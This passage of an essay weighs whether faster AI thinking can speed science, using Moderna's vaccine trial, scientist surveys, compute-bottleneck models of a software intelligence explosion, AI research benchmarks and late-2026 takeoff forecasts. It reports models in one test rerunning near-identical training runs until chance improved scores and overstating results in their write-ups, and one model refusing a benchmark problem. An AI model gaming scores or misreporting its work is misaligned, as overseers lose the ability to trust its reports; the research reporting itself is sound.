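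How good the models look depends partly on how researchers score them. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that the large models beat simple rules on the measures used in several newer comparisons, but concludes that the question is unresolved. *VCLMU* (October 2026), which proposes a new cell model, still cites evidence that deep-learning methods don't outperform simple ones. A superintelligence might build a much better model from the same data, but nobody knows whether the data contain enough information for that.

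### When a simulation can replace experiments

A simulation needs validation because it can fit all the data used to build it and still be wrong about the next case. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine, where each check is slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics, where a computer can check many candidate solutions almost as soon as it generates them. AlphaFold's blind test was unusually cheap because other laboratories were measuring the proteins anyway.

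A validated model can still save a lot of time. Suppose that finding a good drug takes ten two-year mouse studies, each depending on the last, or 20 years in total. Researchers could instead spend two years testing a few hundred varied drugs in parallel and use the results to check a simulation. If it passes, they can simulate all ten studies in an afternoon, then spend two years testing the final drug on real mice. The project would take about four years.

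This works only if the simulation stays reliable for every drug along the way. If each choice leads to a drug unlike any the researchers have tested, they need another two-year study after each choice and save no time. The simulation is also much more useful if it can indicate where it is likely to be wrong. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, so researchers can measure the doubtful parts and often rely on the rest. A cell model that could do the same would be valuable even if it were often wrong.

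### The Moderna vaccine

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how little time faster thinking can save once a design exists. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design two days later.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days after the design |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Researchers finish the design | 0 |
| 7 February | Moderna completes the first batch for human trials | 25 |
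| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 63 |
| 27 July | The large trial begins | 196 |
| 16 November | Moderna announces the first efficacy results | 308 |
| 18 December | US regulators authorise emergency use | 340 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of about eleven months. Even those two days depended on earlier experiments. Researchers studying MERS, a related disease, had already learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. The technique of using mRNA to make the body produce a protein was also decades old. *Contra EY* counts 36 years from its beginnings in 1984 to the first mass-produced mRNA vaccine.

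Eleven months was still much faster than the previous record of about four years, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s. Part of the improvement came from working in parallel, as Kelly's critics recommend. Moderna manufactured doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked, and planned later trials while earlier ones were still running. But it couldn't do everything at once, because the early trials had to show which dose to use in the large one.

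The large trial had about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. To find out whether the vaccine worked, the researchers had to wait for enough people to catch COVID-19 in the ordinary course of their lives. The expected wait is

time = cases needed / (participants × infection rate).

The trial plan called for 151 cases. About 5.7 per cent of the placebo group and 0.3 per cent of the vaccinated group fell ill per year, an average of about 3 per cent. Among 30,000 people, that is roughly 900 cases a year, or 151 in two months. Ten times as many people would produce 151 cases in six days.

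Enrolling more people could not shorten other parts of the trial. The two doses were four weeks apart, and the main analysis counted only cases that began at least two weeks after the second dose. US regulators also wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of safety follow-up after that dose. The table shows how long each requirement would have taken if everybody had joined on the first day.

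| Participants | Time until 151 cases, including the first six weeks | Time until safety follow-up is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 21.5 months | 3 months |
| 30,000 | 3.4 months | 3 months |
| 300,000 | 1.6 months | 3 months |

Enlarging the trial from 3,000 people to 30,000 saves a year and a half. Enlarging it again to 300,000 saves less than two weeks, because the safety follow-up then takes longer than the wait for infections. The real trial took almost five months from its first dose to authorisation, partly because it needed about three months to recruit everyone. A superintelligence with unlimited money and willing volunteers might therefore have saved about two months on this trial. It could perhaps have saved more by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, which would remove the wait for natural infections but not the wait for side effects.

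More participants do help researchers find rare side effects. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, researchers can be about 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one person in 5,000. They could easily miss a rarer reaction. Researchers didn't detect heart inflammation, which occurred mainly in young men, until 2021, after millions of people had received mRNA vaccines. A much larger trial might have found it sooner. But adding participants doesn't reveal a side effect that develops slowly any sooner, unless researchers already know of an early warning sign.

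All of this applies to a developer that wants to know whether its product is safe. A reckless company or a hostile AI could skip the follow-up and accept the risk.

### Where scientists say the delays are

The vaccine is one unusual case. Broader evidence comes from *AI in Science*, in which Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. As Hall reports, about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection.

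This is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts when thinking gets faster and testing doesn't. But research can speed up even while the backlog grows. DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) describes a hypothetical group that used to have ten good ideas a month and test eight of them. With AI, it has a hundred ideas a month and tests ten. Its backlog now grows by 90 ideas a month instead of two, yet it tests a quarter more ideas. If AI also helps the group pick the ten best, the amount it learns may increase by much more than a quarter. That depends on the quality of the ideas, which the survey didn't measure, as Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

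Self-reports are good evidence of where scientists feel held up, but much weaker evidence of how fast science is moving. People may misjudge how much time they save, and the survey had no comparison group working without AI. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Records of what scientists do with AI avoid some of these problems. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. In the accompanying survey, 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but that is a forecast.

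The survey also supports Kelly's objection less than the growing backlogs suggest. According to DeepTech深科技, physical experiments and data collection were the most common main bottleneck, but only 24 per cent of the scientists chose them, and only 30 per cent in the physical sciences and engineering. Many of those who did may have been short of staff, money or equipment rather than waiting for a slow natural process.

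## What studies of AI research show about a fast takeoff

AI research is the hardest case for Kelly's objection. It needs experiments, as he argued in 2017, but they run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or colliders to run. The experiments do need compute, the computing power available for training AI systems and running experiments on them. The steps of a training run also have to happen in order, because each step adjusts the model that the last one produced. If a run has 100,000 steps and each takes at least a second, the run takes at least 28 hours, however many chips the laboratory owns. Ten runs that each depend on the last take at least eleven and a half days.

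With waits this short, AI might speed up the research that produces better AI, which would speed up the research again. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates this way because AI improves its own algorithms, without more hardware. One of the strongest objections is a version of Kelly's, that the research needs experiments, which need compute, and thinking harder doesn't make more chips.

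### The compute bottleneck

Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very capable AI.) He uses a formula that economists apply to labour and capital:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of AI software progress, K is compute, L is the thinking that goes into research, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ (rho) works like θ in Jones's formula. The lower it is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of compute with more thinking. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, progress can never go faster than α^(1/ρ) times today's pace.

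Davidson sets α at one half. The table gives his ceilings and the speeds the formula implies for 1,000 times and a million times today's amount of thinking.

| ρ | 1,000 times the thinking | A million times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's pace | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Epoch AI, a research group, had suggested a value of −0.4 for ρ, based on a study of American manufacturing. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about six times faster, and that pace would fall as good ideas became harder to find. Other estimates from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100 times. The ceiling also depends a good deal on α, which Davidson treats as less important. At ρ = −0.4, lowering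 the weight on compute to 0.3 raises the ceiling to about 20, and raising it to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to about 2.4.

Davidson expects a weaker bottleneck than these estimates suggest. The estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion might multiply the amount of thinking by a million. They also describe firms that hired more workers, not smarter or faster ones. For evidence on smarter researchers, he cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. The median guess was six times.

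Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganise around the inputs they have plenty of. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks. This assumes that they could find a better arrangement mostly by thinking, which is close to what Kelly disputes.

Davidson's argument about the number of experiments is stronger. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability. A sceptic might reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that a laboratory with fixed compute can't run more of those. Davidson answers that the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute over the past decade, so fewer of these experiments were possible, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. He adds that developers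 need only one way to improve AI with little compute, such as extrapolating from small experiments or improving the software around a model.

Davidson also finds low ceilings implausible in themselves, rejecting any below 10 and doubting any below 30. But he bases this on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so that compute would slow an explosion only in its later stages. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite the bottleneck, at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines an explosion as AI developers gaining the equivalent of at least 100,000 times more training compute within a year, without new hardware. If algorithms now become three times more efficient each year, that requires about ten times today's pace of progress. A ceiling of 5.7 times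 today's pace rules that out, but a year at that pace would still make algorithms about 500 times more efficient. Someone could therefore accept the economists' pessimistic figure and still expect a very sudden change.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how much compute limits AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, compute and researchers are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a lack of the other. Their second model accounts for the growing size of the leading AI systems. In that model the two are complements, which implies a ceiling on how far extra researchers can make up for limited compute. The answer therefore depends on whether research needs experiments close to the size of the leading systems, the point on which Davidson and his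 sceptic disagree.

AIs that do research need compute to think as well as to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these two kinds of compute as separate inputs, either of which could run short. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between the two. Davidson mentions a toy example in which an unlimited number of AIs replace an experiment by doing the neural network's calculations in their heads. He doesn't think this is feasible, and it wouldn't save any compute, because the AIs run on chips too.

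### Dividing research among millions of AIs

A laboratory with plenty of compute still has to find a way to use it all at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard models leave out this problem. In those models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. But two teams that write the same paper add no more to knowledge than one. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine the results.

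Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and gives the example of Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people, because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs directly. But they also share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

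What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly this technology improves.

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the standard models are right and an explosion can follow.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress may be faster than before but doesn't keep accelerating.

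Trammell thinks past growth can't show which of these will happen, because a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than difficulty in dividing their work. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how many agents can work on a problem before they start to duplicate each other's work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

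Even the slowest of these outcomes gives Kelly only limited support, because progress could stay several times faster than today's without ever exploding.

### Measuring how well AI does research

Choosing better experiments saves time without extra compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this on eight small research problems in machine learning. A similar problem, published as an example, is to choose the best training text for a small language model from a pool that covers nine languages and is ten times too large. The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single chip, one experiment at a time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt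 on each problem as their standard.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate it would take about 17 hours to match a result that took an expert 40 hours. The average covers seven problems, because the model refused the eighth, and a model's efficiency often varied enormously from problem to problem. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

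Two of Jaffe and Sherburn's other tests almost directly test thinkism. When they made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, think for longer while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by 38 per cent, although the range of uncertainty includes no gain. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the last score and the best prediction that random variation allows. A model that can predict a result doesn't have to run the experiment, so thinking can replace some experiments, but many still have to be run.

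These problems suit AI in one important way, because each has a quick and reliable score. When the researchers hid the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. They also checked 540 of the models' submissions and found no genuinely new ideas. But the experts' submissions contained none either, so this may reflect the size of the problems more than the limits of AI.

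Jaffe and Sherburn then added their results to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In that model, progress sustains itself only if each extra point on a general index of AI ability raises research effort by about 17 per cent. Reported gains suggest the actual figure is about 9 per cent. Choosing experiments better could close the gap, but mainly in a laboratory that spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of the budget still goes to human researchers, progress can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of it.

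*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. With that method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing, 75 times as much as in TasteVal, but no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the published method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

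Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. A person therefore has to check everything, which uses up some of the time the AI saves. Newer models that had probably learned about the paper in training still didn't match it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

The two tests measure different things. TasteVal gives the AI a problem that somebody else has chosen and that known techniques are enough to make progress on, while in Epoch's test the AI needs a new technique, and has to build it and recognise whether it works. TasteVal compared its models with experts who had the same compute, whereas Epoch compared its models with a published success and left out the human projects that failed. Epoch also tested only one invention, with two models older than Opus 5.5.

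AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies with a similar outcome. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

### The November 2026 forecasts

AI progress can speed up well before AI can do all the research alone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think it already has. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and they now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AIs, even if the humans were the best in the world. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will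 beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The biggest reason for the change was a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the main figures. Since October 2025, the combined test score of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. METR guessed that AI now causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

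That figure is uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and at the low end AI's contribution would be less than a tenth. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence. In a later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

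The 1.7 figure doesn't settle the argument about compute either. It is below even the lowest ceiling in Davidson's table, so it is compatible with every value of ρ there. The ceilings also assume that nobody adds hardware, whereas Anthropic could add some during that time.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive, and got dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. They got the earliest date by keeping only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7 figure. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. That could mean AI is moving unusually fast, the model was wrong, or the 1.7 estimate is too high. Most of the simpler methods extend recent trends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

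The group's forecasting record suggests some caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Even the lower figure is far from the stagnation that a strict reading of Kelly would suggest.

### From better AI to new physical technology

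These forecasts concern AI research, and fast progress there wouldn't remove the waits in a biology laboratory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could make biological discoveries at least ten times faster, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He was very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and many depend on earlier results.

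Amodei's estimate is a guess, and he sells AI, but he gives a reason for it. He argues that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that people could have made some of them much sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anybody used it to edit genes. This resembles Anissimov's point about the hot-air balloon and suggests that better thinking could remove some long delays without making cells grow faster. Amodei accepts almost all of Kelly's weak claim, but his estimate contradicts the strong one.

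William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse go further in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, arguing that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They estimate that the total amount of thinking AI does is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount people do, so once AI could match human researchers, it would soon add an enormous amount of research effort. But more thinking can't speed up every task, so their conclusion holds only if AI also shortens physical experiments or finds important technologies that require few of them.

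Another objection is that a software explosion might produce an AI that excels at AI research but not much else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists whose newsletter described the two case studies, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). An AI could master Go by playing against itself, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Self-driving cars improved far more slowly, because their developers had to gather experience on real roads without hurting anyone. Running a hospital or negotiating a treaty may also require experience that no computer can generate, and some of the consequences take years to appear.

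This would delay broad competence more than it would delay better AI research, which mostly takes place on computers. A better AI might also need less experience, just as people can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Thousands of copies could work in different hospitals at once and pool what they learned, though they would still have to wait for the slowest consequences to appear.
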